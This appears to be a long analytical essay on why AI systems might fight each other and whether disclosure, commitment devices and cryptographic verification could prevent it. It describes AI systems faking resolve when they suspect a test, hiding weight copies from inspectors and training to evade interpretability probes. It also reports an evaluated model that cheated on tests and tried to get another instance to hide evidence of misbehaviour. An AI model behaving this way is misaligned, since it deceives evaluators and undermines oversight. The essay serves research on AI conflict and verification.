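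The comparison with war is limited because the agents in the model learn only from their own results, whereas an AI system could study other systems' conflicts, run simulations, or practise parts of an attack on a test network. This would probably reduce its uncertainty a good deal. It can also create false confidence, as happened with KataGo, whose enormous record of practice games did not include the strategy that beat it. The paper's theorem is also about where markets end up after a long time, but two AI systems might fight before their beliefs had settled.

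### Which agent acts first

If many agents could each start a war, peace depends on the most confident of them. Even when the agents judge their chances correctly on average, the first to act is likely to have overrated its chances.

Suppose each of n agents is considering trying to seize control of a shared resource. Each has a true 30% chance of success, but estimates that chance with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If victory is worth 1 to each agent, the status quo is worth 0.4 and fighting reduces an agent's payoff by 0.1, so an agent attacks if it puts its chance of success above 50%.

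| Number of agents | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that at least one attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 42% | 11% |
| 10 | 45% | 21% |
| 50 | 52% | 68% |
| 100 | 55% | 90% |
| 500 | 60% | over 99% |

An attack is actually worth only 0.2 to the agent that makes it, half of what the agent gives up. The highest of several agents' estimates tends to be too high, just as a single agent tends to overrate the plan it ranks best. This excess grows more slowly as agents are added. For n agents whose errors have standard deviation σ, it averages at most σ√(2 ln n). Increasing the number of agents from one to ten adds about 15 points to the highest estimate, and increasing it from ten to a hundred adds only about 10.

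The table is based on independent errors among the agents, which probably exaggerates the effect. A thousand copies of one model would largely share its errors, and even models from different developers often make similar mistakes. If three-quarters of the variance in the errors is common to all the agents, the average excess is half as large. The shared error is also a separate danger, because when it is positive, all the agents are too confident at once.

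Developers might replace badly calibrated agents before those agents could start a war, because an agent that overrates its chances would lose money when it trades and waste effort on projects that fail. If such screening halved the standard deviation to five points, the chance that at least one of 100 agents attacks would fall from 90% to about 0.3%.

But screening removes only the errors that show up in trading and ordinary work. Suppose the ten-point spread in the table combines two independent errors: a general tendency to be too confident or too cautious, with a standard deviation of six points, and an error specific to war, with a standard deviation of eight. If screening removed all of the general error and none of the war-specific error, the chance of an attack among 100 agents would still be about 46%. The strength of the reply therefore depends on whether agents that are well calibrated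 at work are also well calibrated about war, and the forecasting results do not settle this.

A sophisticated agent could also learn from the restraint of others. If 99 similar agents have had the same opportunity and none has attacked, a hundredth that is inclined to attack should suspect that it is mistaken. Philosophers call the underlying problem the unilateralist's curse. This inference is less useful when the agents differ in strength, since the others may have held back because they were weaker. An agent may also not know how many others have considered an attack and decided against it.

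The first agent to attack may have judged its chances correctly. It may have more resolve than the others, or be more willing to gamble, and so attack at odds that they would correctly refuse. After a single defeat, observers would find it hard to tell such an agent from an overconfident one.

Competition can also make an agent act before it has checked its estimate. Suppose an agent thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, and some months of testing would tell it which. Attacking now has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If it tests first, it will attack if its chance is 90%, which is worth 0.8, and keep the peace if its chance is 30%, which is worth 0.4. Testing first therefore has an expected value of 0.6, so the agent should wait.

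If another agent might seize the resource while the agent waits, leaving it with nothing, waiting is worth only 0.6(1 − h), where h is the probability that this happens. Once h is above one in six, the agent expects to do better by attacking immediately, even though it knows that it may be badly wrong about its chances and that it could find out. This can happen even if no rival plans to attack, since the calculation depends on what the agent believes about its rivals' plans. Two agents that each wrongly expected the other to attack soon could both skip the tests that would have kept them at peace.

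Another commenter on Hua's post expects the first AI systems that try to take over to overestimate their chances and fail partway, which would give people more warning than most takeover scenarios assume. Such a failure would also give other agents some evidence about a kind of conflict they had never seen, but one defeat may not change their beliefs much. For example, an agent as confident as if it had won eight contests out of ten would lower its estimated chance of winning from 80% to about 73% if it treated another system's defeat as its own.

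## Whether sharing information would prevent conflict

If A is about to fight because it underrates B, B has a reason to correct A's estimate. B may be able to do this by showing A its code, resources or test results in a form that A can check, which economists call verifiable disclosure. Boasts and threats won't help, because a weak B would make the same ones. Even if AI systems could prove that their disclosures are genuine, which is a separate question, preventing the fight this way would still require B to be willing to disclose and the two agents to reach similar conclusions from what they share.

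### Why silence can give an agent away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument, now called unraveling, that implies an agent may end up disclosing its strength even if it would rather not. Suppose agent B's chance of beating agent A is 75%, 50% or 25%. B knows which, but A considers all three equally likely. Each would lose 10% of the prize's value by fighting. If B proves its strength, the two avoid fighting and split the savings equally, which gives B a share of the prize equal to its chance of winning. If B stays silent, A offers it a share equal to its average chance of winning across the strengths at which it might stay silent.

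If every type of B stayed silent, A would offer 0.5. The strongest type can get 0.65 by fighting and 0.75 by proving its strength, so it discloses. A then knows that a silent B is one of the other two types, so it lowers its offer. This gives the middle type a reason to disclose as well.

| Types that might be silent | A's offer to a silent B | What the strongest of them gets by fighting | What it gets by proving its strength |
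|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 50% and 25% | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 50% and 25% | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Only the weakest type of B has no reason to disclose its strength, so if B stays silent, A can infer that B is the weakest type. A can work this out before B discloses anything, so the possibility of disclosure alone may be enough to prevent a fight.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) notes that unraveling holds under a range of conditions but not always. A longer version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), cites a sufficient condition from Hagenbach and colleagues. All types disclose if there is no loop of types in which each would like to pass for the next. The example above has no loop because weaker types want to pass for stronger ones and never the reverse. But a strong agent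 that plans a surprise attack may want to look weak. If weak agents also want to look strong to win concessions, there is a loop, and full disclosure is no longer guaranteed.

### When strong agents stay silent

A can draw conclusions from B's silence only if it knows that B could have disclosed its strength. Suppose half of all Bs cannot prove their strength. The two stronger types still disclose if they can, but a quarter of the silent Bs are now of the strongest type. A offers each silent B about 0.44, and those of the strongest type fight rather than accept it.

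B must also gain something from disclosure. The strongest type of B can get 0.65 by fighting, and proving its strength would gain it only 0.1 more, which is its half of what the two sides save by not fighting. If producing the proof would use up more than 0.1, it will stay silent and fight.

B gains nothing by proving its strength if A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because A will then offer exactly the 0.65 that B could get by fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that a strong country with nothing else to hide prefers to prove its strength, but in their model the other country makes such an offer, so the strong one is indifferent and may not disclose its strength. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a class of games in which full disclosure, partial disclosure and complete concealment can all be equilibria. It contrasts them with games where unraveling occurs because every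 group of silent types contains one that would strictly prefer A to know its type.

Commitment can also prevent unraveling. If B binds itself to total secrecy before it knows how strong it will be, and A knows this, A learns nothing from B's silence. A developer that never lets outsiders inspect any of its systems does something similar. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) predicts that the ability to commit increases how much information gets through when that information is unverifiable and reduces it when the information is verifiable. Commitment can make unverifiable claims more believable, but it can also let an agent withhold verifiable information without looking weak.

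The obstacle that most concerns DiGiovanni and Clifton is that B may be unable to prove its strength without exposing a weakness. In their example, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar, B has a weak point in one of two places. A gains from a sneak attack on the right place but loses more from an attack on the wrong one, so it will not attack blindly. But if B lets A's inspectors assess its army, they will also find the weak point.

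Suppose a successful sneak attack would gain A 0.1 and lose B 0.2, while an attack on the wrong place would lose A 0.15. An attack is then worth −0.025 to A on average if A doesn't know where to strike, and 0.1 if it does. Even if A responded to the inspection by offering a strong B 0.75 of the prize, the sneak attack would leave B with only 0.55, so B does better to hide its strength and fight, which is worth 0.65 to it. As in Slantchev and Tarar's model, a strong B fights if A thinks there is only a 40% chance that B is strong.

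The problem would disappear if B could prove its strength and keep its weak point hidden. This may be difficult for AI systems. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that disclosure might require an agent to share its source code or all of a neural network's parameters, and that the network may not store different kinds of information in separate parts. They also cite an example from economics in which a firm withholds information because disclosing it would reveal a secret technology.

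Even the freedom to disclose any fact separately is not always enough to prevent conflict. In another of the paper's examples, a village lies along two adjacent sides of a square mountain, and its warriors are camped somewhere on the mountain. The warriors are stronger the further they are from both of those sides. An attacker wants to land its paratroopers as close as possible to the warriors, while the village wants them to land as far as possible from its houses.

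If a village discloses nothing, the attacker lands at the average position of warriors in silent villages. These positions form an L-shaped strip along the two sides, and the average of an L can lie at its inner corner, which is as far from the houses as any point in the strip. When it does, no silent village would gain by disclosing its warriors' position. In the three-type example, the strongest silent type was always above the average, so the unraveling continued. Here the unraveling stops when the strip is about 0.38 times as wide as the mountain. If all positions are equally likely, about 62% of villages stay silent and fight, in some cases when dividing the territory would have been better for both sides.

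### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its private information only if the other side has bound itself to a stated agreement. In the example with the weak point, B would open itself to inspection only if A had committed to give B a fair share and not attack the weak point.

DiGiovanni and Clifton model this as a game in which each side submits a device instead of choosing an action directly. A device is a rule that takes the other side's device as input and determines two things: whether to disclose, and what to do next. Suppose A and B each submit a device that works as follows:

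- If the other side has submitted the agreed device, disclose everything and carry out the agreement.
- If it has submitted anything else, disclose nothing and act so as to hold down its payoff.

Let x(t) be what an agent of type t expects from the agreement, and v(t) the most it could expect if the other side withheld its information and punished it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the agreement is an equilibrium if it is feasible and

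x(t) ≥ v(t)

for every type of each agent. An agent that submits some other device gets at most v(t), so it has nothing to gain. They also prove the converse, that no equilibrium gives any type less than v(t). The agreements that meet the condition include efficient ones, meaning that no alternative would make one side better off without making the other worse off. A war that both sides would have paid to avoid is not efficient, so rational agents with such devices always have an equilibrium without one.

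Conditional agreements can achieve less without verification. Forges (2013) had proved a similar theorem for agents that can make conditional commitments but cannot prove their private information. These agents' agreements must also give nobody a reason to lie. This condition rules out giving each agent a share equal to its chance of winning, because a weak B would claim to be strong and collect 0.75 instead of 0.25. Verifiable disclosures make that lie impossible, so the extra condition is unnecessary.

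Clifton and colleagues suggest settling such disputes by a lottery weighted by true strength. B discloses its strength and its secret military technology, and A commits in advance not to exploit the secret and to accept the lottery. If B has a 75% chance of winning the war, it also has a 75% chance of winning the lottery. On average, the lottery is then worth 0.75 to B and 0.25 to A, compared with 0.65 and 0.15 from fighting. But both sides must honour the result. If B attacked whenever it lost the lottery, its overall chance of getting the prize would be about 94%.

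A might still prefer risking a fight to using the lottery. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is strong and would have a 75% chance of winning a fight, and a 60% chance that B is weak and would have a 25% chance. Without disclosure, A demands 0.85. A weak B accepts and a strong B fights, so A averages 0.57. With the lottery, A never fights, but it averages only 0.55 because a weak B now gets 0.25 instead of 0.15.

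The lottery is still an equilibrium under the theorem, because if A refused to take part, B's device would fight and A would get 0.45. But A would be agreeing under threat. A would do better to promise B 0.75 only if B proves it is strong, and to keep offering 0.15 if B stays silent. There would again be no war, and A would average 0.61. The theorem shows that peaceful agreements are possible, but the two sides may still disagree about which one to adopt.

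The commitments are the most demanding part of the proposal. Each agent has to commit to what it will disclose and what it will do, make those commitments depend on the other's, and let the other see them. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems can do this yet, and present the theorem as an ideal to aim for.

The devices in the theorem also cooperate only if the other device is exactly the one they expect, so two agents with equally peaceful intentions could fight because their developers had written different code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct a program that responds to what the other program does instead of how it is written. To find out, it simulates the other program, which may be simulating it in turn. To keep this from going on forever, each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A rival can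 exploit this, but it gains at most

u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where u is the largest payoff available to anyone. If ε is 1%, the most a rival could gain is about 2% of u. The program also occasionally punishes an agent that would have cooperated.

Another problem with showing a program to a rival is that the rival may be able to read the private information directly from the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what both sides have agreed to share. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. They also warn that independently trained agents may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

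### Whether rational AI systems would ever fight

People who discuss AI bargaining online have long argued about whether sufficiently rational AI systems would fight at all. One side thinks they would not, because war wastes resources. Two rational agents would instead work out how likely each was to win and divide the prize in proportion. If one had a secret advantage, the other could promise it a larger share if an agreed check confirmed the advantage. This is an informal version of conditional disclosure.

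Some on this side add that the agents could simulate the war and accept the result as binding, which would help even if they disagreed about the odds. Suppose again that A puts its chance of winning at 0.6, B puts its own at 0.7, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, so no division satisfies both. Each expects to win, and a simulation would avoid the loss from fighting, so both would prefer it to a real war.

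A simulation can replace a war only if the loser honours the result. If B's real chance of winning is 0.4 and the winner of a single simulation takes everything, a losing B could still get 0.3 of the prize on average by starting a real war. The agents could avoid this by running the simulation a thousand times and dividing the prize according to how often each side won. If A won 600 times and B accepted this as evidence of its chances, B would have no reason to break the agreement, because it would prefer 0.4 of the prize to a war worth 0.3.

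The simulation would also have to be accurate. It would need to include both sides' plans, which each would want to keep secret, and each side would argue for assumptions that favoured it. It could still leave out weaknesses that neither side knew about. A simulation based on KataGo's own estimates of its winning chances would have predicted an easy win over the program that beat it. A match between a copy of KataGo and that program would have predicted the loss. AI systems could perhaps stage such matches for a fight over a computer network, but they could not copy everything that matters in a physical war.

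Others suggest that two AI systems could merge by building a joint successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals. The systems would have to agree on the weights, and these would depend on which of them would have won a war, so their original disagreement would return.

The other side replies that an information gap large enough to make agents fight might also be large enough to keep them from agreeing to share information. One participant proposed testing this by adding a stage before negotiation to the standard bargaining model, so that the players can first agree on a disclosure procedure. A simple example is the deal in which A promises B 0.75 if B proves it is strong.

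In that example the information gap is not a serious obstacle. Only a strong B would have fought, and a strong B gains 0.1 from the deal. A also gains 0.1 if B is strong, and loses nothing otherwise. However, A's interest in the deal depends on how likely it thinks it is that B is strong. If A puts the chance at 40%, the deal is worth 0.04 to it. At 5%, the deal is worth only 0.005, and A will not agree if its share of the inspection costs more than that. The more overconfident A is, the less it will pay for the information that would correct it. But a strong B knows that it is strong, so it could offer to pay the full cost of the inspection.

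The sceptics' argument is more convincing when even proposing to share information would hurt the system that proposes it. By telling A that it has a secret advantage, B gives A a reason to look for it. If A finds it and repairs its defences, B loses the advantage and gains nothing. B may also worry that A could cheat on its commitments in a way B has not thought of. In such cases B might prefer to fight while its advantage lasts.

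### Disagreements that survive full disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem assumes that the agents share a prior and that each knows its own type. In their war example, both sides also know how strength translates into a chance of winning. If these assumptions fail, two agents could disclose everything and still fight.

Agents with different priors could not settle a conflict even by a weighted lottery, because they would still disagree about the weights after sharing all their evidence.

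Some participants in the online debate propose to remove this difficulty by treating different priors as different values. An agent that thinks a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads will make the same choices as one that thinks the chance is 50% but cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads. An expected-utility maximiser multiplies each outcome's probability by its value, so only the product matters:

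0.9 × u(heads) + 0.1 × u(tails) = 0.5 × 1.8 u(heads) + 0.5 × 0.2 u(tails).

Two agents can almost always describe themselves as having the same prior by rescaling their values in this way. The exception is when one of them considers an outcome impossible.

The mathematics is correct, but it does not create a settlement where there was none. Suppose A says that B's chance of winning is 0.4, and B, which believes it is 0.7, agrees to describe itself as sharing A's estimate. To keep its preferences the same, B must then multiply the value of anything it gets in the cases where it would win by 1.75 (0.7/0.4), and in the other cases by 0.5 (0.3/0.6). A guaranteed share s is still worth s to B, since 0.4 × 1.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1. A fight is still worth 0.6, which is 0.4 × 1.75 minus the 0.1 that B loses by fighting. B still refuses anything less than 0.6 and A still insists on 0.5, which together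 exceed the 1 available, so they fight.

The new description may help the agents see that they could bet on their disagreement. B cares most about the cases where it would win a war, and A about the cases where A would win, so both would accept an agreement that gave the prize to whichever would have won. A binding simulated war does this. But if only a real war can show who would have won, the agents can't carry out the agreement. A would also have to know B's real prior, and B could exaggerate its confidence to get better terms. If B is miscalibrated, it will still lose more often than it expects, even if its error is described as a preference.

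Sharing facts also does little for an agent that reasons badly from them. Exchanging conclusions may not correct rivals' errors either, since the models in Prasad and Nguyen's debates stayed overconfident even when they could see each other's bets. A could point out the error in B's reasoning, but B would know that A stood to gain if B became less confident, so B would need a way to check the correction for itself.

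Disclosure can even cause a fight if it corrects only one side's beliefs. For instance, if both sides overrate A, B might learn the truth from what A discloses while A keeps its old estimate.

An agent may also not know its own strength, and so be unable to tell a rival how strong it is. KataGo's developers could have given an opponent all of the program's parameters without either side realising the program had a fatal weakness. The opponent could then have discovered the weakness by practising against a copy, as Wang and colleagues' program did. An agent therefore has a reason to keep its parameters secret even if it believes it has nothing to hide.

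Suppose B believes that it has a 75% chance of winning, but an undiscovered flaw makes its real chance 50%. B gives A a copy of itself to prove its strength. A tests the copy, finds the flaw and offers 0.5. B still expects 0.65 from a fight, so it refuses. A could change B's mind by showing it the flaw, but B might then repair it. A will therefore want a commitment from B before disclosing the flaw. B could agree to settle as if the flaw were still there, but it would have to agree before it knew what the flaw was.

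### When better disclosure makes conflict more likely

Clifton and colleagues warn that even if perfect commitment and disclosure would end this kind of conflict, small improvements in either could make it worse. For example, they say, agents whose commitments are more credible may commit to carrying out threats more often.

Suppose A can again threaten to do damage worth 10 unless a rival hands over resources worth 3, and A would lose 1 by carrying out the threat. If only 10% of rivals believe A and give in, threatening them loses A 0.6 on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1), so A makes no threats. If A's commitments become more credible and half of its rivals give in, A gains 1 on average. It then threatens everyone and has to carry out half of its threats. If all of its rivals believe it, they all give in and A never destroys anything, although they still lose their resources. The most destruction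 therefore happens when credibility has improved but is still far from perfect.

Letting more agents disclose their strength can also make fights more common. In the earlier example, half of all Bs could not prove their strength, and one dispute in six ended in a fight. If 70% of Bs can prove their strength instead of 50%, silence becomes stronger evidence of weakness, and A lowers its offer to a silent B from about 0.44 to 0.39. A middling B can get 0.4 by fighting, so one that cannot prove its strength would have accepted the old offer but refuses the new one. As a result, the share of disputes that end in a fight rises to one in five. Fights become rarer again only when still more Bs can prove their strength, falling to one dispute in fifteen at 90%. These figures depend on the simple rule that A uses to make its offers, but they show that giving more agents the means to disclose can hurt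 those that still lack it.

Clifton and colleagues think early AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can examine each other's inner workings or build more transparent successors. Building such a successor could also take so long that a system would fall dangerously far behind its rivals.

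## Whether AI systems could verify what a rival discloses

An AI system, unlike a government, could give a rival a copy of itself to question. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AGIs could let rivals inspect such copies until the rivals understood what commitments the originals had made. A reader of their post asked how a rival would know that the copy was genuine. One of the authors replied that this was an important question, and that overlooking it can make people too optimistic about inspection. Many researchers have studied programs that read each other's source code, but the author knew of no work explaining how a program could get good evidence that it had received the other's real code. Clifton and colleagues had assumed that AGIs might solve such practical problems in ways nobody can foresee, but the author conceded that AGIs might also find unforeseen ways to deceive each other.

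If system A had a copy of its rival B, inspecting the copy would have a large advantage over watching B from outside, because A could test it in situations that A could never stage with B itself, such as a war that B is losing. These tests might distinguish between two explanations of B that both fit all its past behaviour. But A would have to know that the copy matches the system B really uses, that B has no other copies or stronger systems hidden, and that the copy acts as it would if nobody were inspecting it. A would also have to infer B's strength and resolve from what it found.

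### Whether the copy is genuine

Suppose B sends A a file containing its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. A can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short string that would change completely if B altered a single weight. To check that B is running the same weights, A also needs the fingerprint of the weights that B's chips are using, and it can't rely on B to report that truthfully.

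Hardware attestation could supply this fingerprint. It typically works as follows:

- The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
- When the chip starts, it records the fingerprints of the software and weights that it loads.
- A sends the chip a new random number, so that B cannot reuse an old report.
- The chip signs the random number and the fingerprints, and A checks the signature.

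If the fingerprints match, that chip has loaded the same weights that A received. But anyone who has extracted the secret key can sign a false report, and a manufacturer can build the chip to produce one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider attestation as a way for states to check each other's AI projects. They note that some versions of the necessary features are already common in AI chips. But they count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems, and they list as an open research question how to confirm, by scanning a finished chip, that it matches its published design.

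B may not want to give A its weights at all. A zero-knowledge proof would let B convince A that a statement about the weights is true without revealing anything else about them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents one for auditors of language models. The auditor and the developer first agree on the type of network and on how to score it. The developer then publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint and binds the developer to one set of weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this, because a developer that saw them earlier could train a model to do well on them. Finally, the developer runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights produced the claimed score.

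Producing such a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check it in less than half a second. These times come from benchmarks of only the network's main operations, so a complete proof would take longer. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion parameters would need almost three hours for the same amount of text.

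*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) shows how to divide the work of proving a language model's computation. The model processes text in layers, each of which uses only the previous layer's output and its own weights. The company running the model proves each layer separately and attaches fingerprints of the layer's input and output. The verifier checks every proof and confirms that each layer's output matches the next layer's input and that all the layers use the weights the company committed to. Because the proofs are separate, many processors can work on them at once. Wang measured complete layers only in networks much narrower than GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, Wang projects that proving the layers one after another would take about 14 minutes, and that proving them in parallel on 12 graphics processors would take about two.

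These proofs tie an answer to a set of weights, but they don't show that B uses those weights for anything else. B could commit to a model that it built for the inspection and run a different one the next day. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar trick called fairwashing, in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model and gives customers a biased one. To rule out a swap, A would need both a proof about the weights and an attestation that B's chips have loaded the same weights. Liang and colleagues' method would still leave a small gap, because it proves facts about a rounded version of the weights. The rounded version has a different fingerprint, so B would also have to prove that it had rounded the right weights.

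B could prove every answer it gives, but this would take a great deal of computation. Anchuri and colleagues report that cryptographic proofs typically multiply the computation required by a thousand or more, and that an earlier system, zkLLM, needs around 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with up to 13 billion parameters. Their own method takes milliseconds because it checks only a sample. The server commits to the value of every artificial neuron in the computation. The client picks a neuron in the final layer at random and checks that its value follows from the values of the neurons feeding into it. The client then picks one of those neurons and repeats the check, continuing back to the original input. In the experiments, this test always caught a server that had substituted a model with very different behaviour.

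A rival could be harder to catch than a careless cloud provider. The guarantee covers only models that behave very differently from the real one, and a fake copy of B might differ only in how it responds to threats. Anchuri and colleagues also rely partly on repeated checks and penalties for cheating. If each check has a 20% chance of exposing a fake, ten independent checks have an 89% chance. But B may need to deceive A only once, and if it then wins a war, there may be nobody left to punish it. The method also reveals some of the values inside the network, so it lacks the secrecy that made zero-knowledge proofs attractive.

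### Where the inspection could take place

A could test B inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to read. B would load its encrypted weights and A its encrypted tests. The hardware would attest that it was running the program both had approved. The program would then run the tests, release only the agreed result and delete everything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton's secure box would need to work roughly this way.

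An enclave protects A's secrets as well as B's, because neither side needs to see the other's input. In Wang's system, by contrast, whoever runs the model can read the questions. If A asked B's copy how it would respond to the loss of a particular cable, B would learn that A was thinking about that cable.

The two sides still have to agree on whose hardware to use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes running privacy-preserving computations in a data centre that both sides have verified, and adding special-purpose verification hardware to ordinary data centres. It estimates that such a scheme is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues similarly want small clusters of chips that both sides can physically guard, but they caution that many of the technologies they discuss do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts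 to defeat them.

A trusted third party could do the inspection instead. A current example is METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In June 2026 it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). For this evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and answers to questions about risk. METR says it did not change any conclusions at OpenAI's request, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR also warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. Two hostile AI systems would need an inspector that neither could silence, bribe or hack.

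The inspector could do less if the rivals checked each other. Anchuri and colleagues describe a procedure for two servers that run the same computation and report different answers. The servers compare their results halfway through. If they agree there, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until a referee has only one step to check. A computation with a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. The procedure works if at least one server is honest, and A would have a strong reason to expose a false claim by B. But A would need to run B's weights to take part.

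### Copies that B has not declared

Attestation can show what a particular chip has loaded, but it provides no information about chips that A doesn't know about. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on chips with built-in verification devices, likewise notes that checks in equipped data centres cannot reveal activity in others, so a race could continue in secret.

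Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared computing as a separate problem. A would have to account for everything B's known data centres do and also establish that B has no hidden ones. For the first task, they suggest devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or power meters that show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. For the second, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave.

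These proposals are better suited to finding a secret training project than a secret copy of a trained model. Baker and colleagues limit their study to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. A trained model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train, and its weights fit on ordinary storage drives. B could keep a copy switched off until a war began. Baker and colleagues also propose interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers. The value of these measures depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and an AI system that ran its own data centre might need no human accomplices.

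Participants in an online discussion suggested using up B's spare computing power. Suppose A knows that B has 10,000 chips and that the program B has agreed to run needs 4,000. A could require B to spend the other 6,000 on puzzles that take a lot of computing to solve but are easy to check. If B returned the solutions on time, it should have no chips left to run a hidden copy. But B might know a faster way to solve the puzzles, or have chips that A had never counted. B would also have no computing power left to defend itself, so it would probably agree only if the test were short or a much stronger rival imposed it.

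A hidden copy undermines some disclosures but not others. If B wants to prove that it is strong, extra copies only make it stronger than A thinks, and B has no reason to hide them unless it is planning a surprise. The danger is greater when disclosure depends on a promise. B might reveal a weak point because A has promised not to attack it. If the promise binds only the version of A that B has inspected, another version could learn about the weak point and attack it.

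### A copy that knows it is being inspected

Even if a copy of B is proven genuine, its behaviour under inspection may not be typical. If B acts differently whenever it suspects a test, a perfect copy will too.

Current models can recognise tests. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about METR's evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was easy to see. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it might have learned to avoid detection.

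Resolve is especially easy to fake in a test. Suppose B would accept half of the prize, because a fight is worth only 0.4 of the prize to it. A tests this by offering 0.5 to a copy of B, which can't be sure whether the offer is real. If the copy refuses a test offer, A will conclude that B is tougher than it is and offer 0.6 in the real negotiation, so B gains 0.1. If it refuses a real offer, there is a fight and B loses 0.1. The copy will therefore refuse whenever it thinks a test is more likely than a real offer. A could get an honest answer only by making the copy believe that the offer was at least as likely to be real as a test, which becomes difficult if A wants to run hundreds of tests.

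A has some advantages, since it controls everything the copy sees and can erase the copy's memory after each test. But A must invent a convincing version of B's circumstances, including facts B has kept secret. Blandfort and Pawar found that invented scenarios can be poor substitutes for real ones, even without deliberate deception.

### Proving strength

Strength is easier to prove than weakness. B can fail a test on purpose, but without help or cheating it cannot solve a problem beyond its abilities. If B breaks into a test network that A built, A learns that B can do at least that much, whether or not A has a genuine copy of B. This evidence is useful when A is about to fight because it underrates B. It is much less useful when B wants to show that it is too weak to be a threat, since A cannot rule out that B failed on purpose.

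B might also lose its advantage by demonstrating it, since A could then repair the flaw that let B in. In principle, B could instead give a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that B has a program that defeats A's software without revealing the program. But A would still learn that there was a flaw to look for.

Much of B's strength depends on things other than its weights. Two identical models would have very different prospects in a war if one had ten times as many chips, an ally with an army, or a stolen password. B could prove how many chips it has by opening its data centres. It would struggle to prove that an ally will keep its word, because the ally may not have decided whether to.

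METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that even the abilities that lie in a model's weights are hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in these tests than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the attempts in which METR had detected cheating.

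| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. METR concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

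A rival might have good reason to prefer a different figure from METR's standard one. A war has no rule against exploiting flaws in the other side's computers, so it would be a mistake to treat a talent for doing so as failure. But GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's tests, and a rival's defences might not contain similar ones. After seeing the same results, B could argue for a time horizon of 270 hours and A for one of 11. They would still have to convert a time horizon into a chance of winning, and nobody knows how to do this, as Goldstein pointed out about test scores in general.

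### Proving resolve

Resolve seems better suited to inspection, because a model's weights shape how it balances a prize against the losses from fighting. If B had an explicit formula for its goals, it could prove what the formula was. But today's models have no such formula, and their goals, if that is the right word, are spread across billions of weights.

Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. One method is to train a probe, like the ones Sobotka and colleagues used to find what models believed about their opponents. A probe for resolve would need examples of a model's internal activity, each labelled with how much loss the model would accept. A could generate examples by putting the copy of B through staged disputes, but the labels would be wrong if the copy was pretending to be tough. The probe might then learn to detect the pretence instead of the resolve.

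Interpretability would be more useful if it could show whether the copy thought it was being tested. A could then discard the results of tests the copy recognized and rely on the others, without reading resolve directly from the weights. But if B knew about the method, it could train itself so that the method wouldn't detect such thoughts.

Even if A learned exactly how B's weights respond to every situation, it would still need to know which situation B was in. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained until a deadline approached, then became willing to use nuclear weapons, even though its weights had not changed. A model's instructions and stored memories can also change its behavior without changing its weights, and B's operator can rewrite them in seconds. An attestation would therefore have to cover these as well as the weights.

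B's developer could also train it to be more stubborn after the inspection. A would notice at its next check, because the fingerprint of B's weights would have changed, but it would not know how the training had affected B and would have to inspect it again. If the developer updated B every week, A would need to inspect it almost continuously. And if B's human operators make the final decision about whether to fight, inspecting B's weights will not reveal how much the operators would endure.

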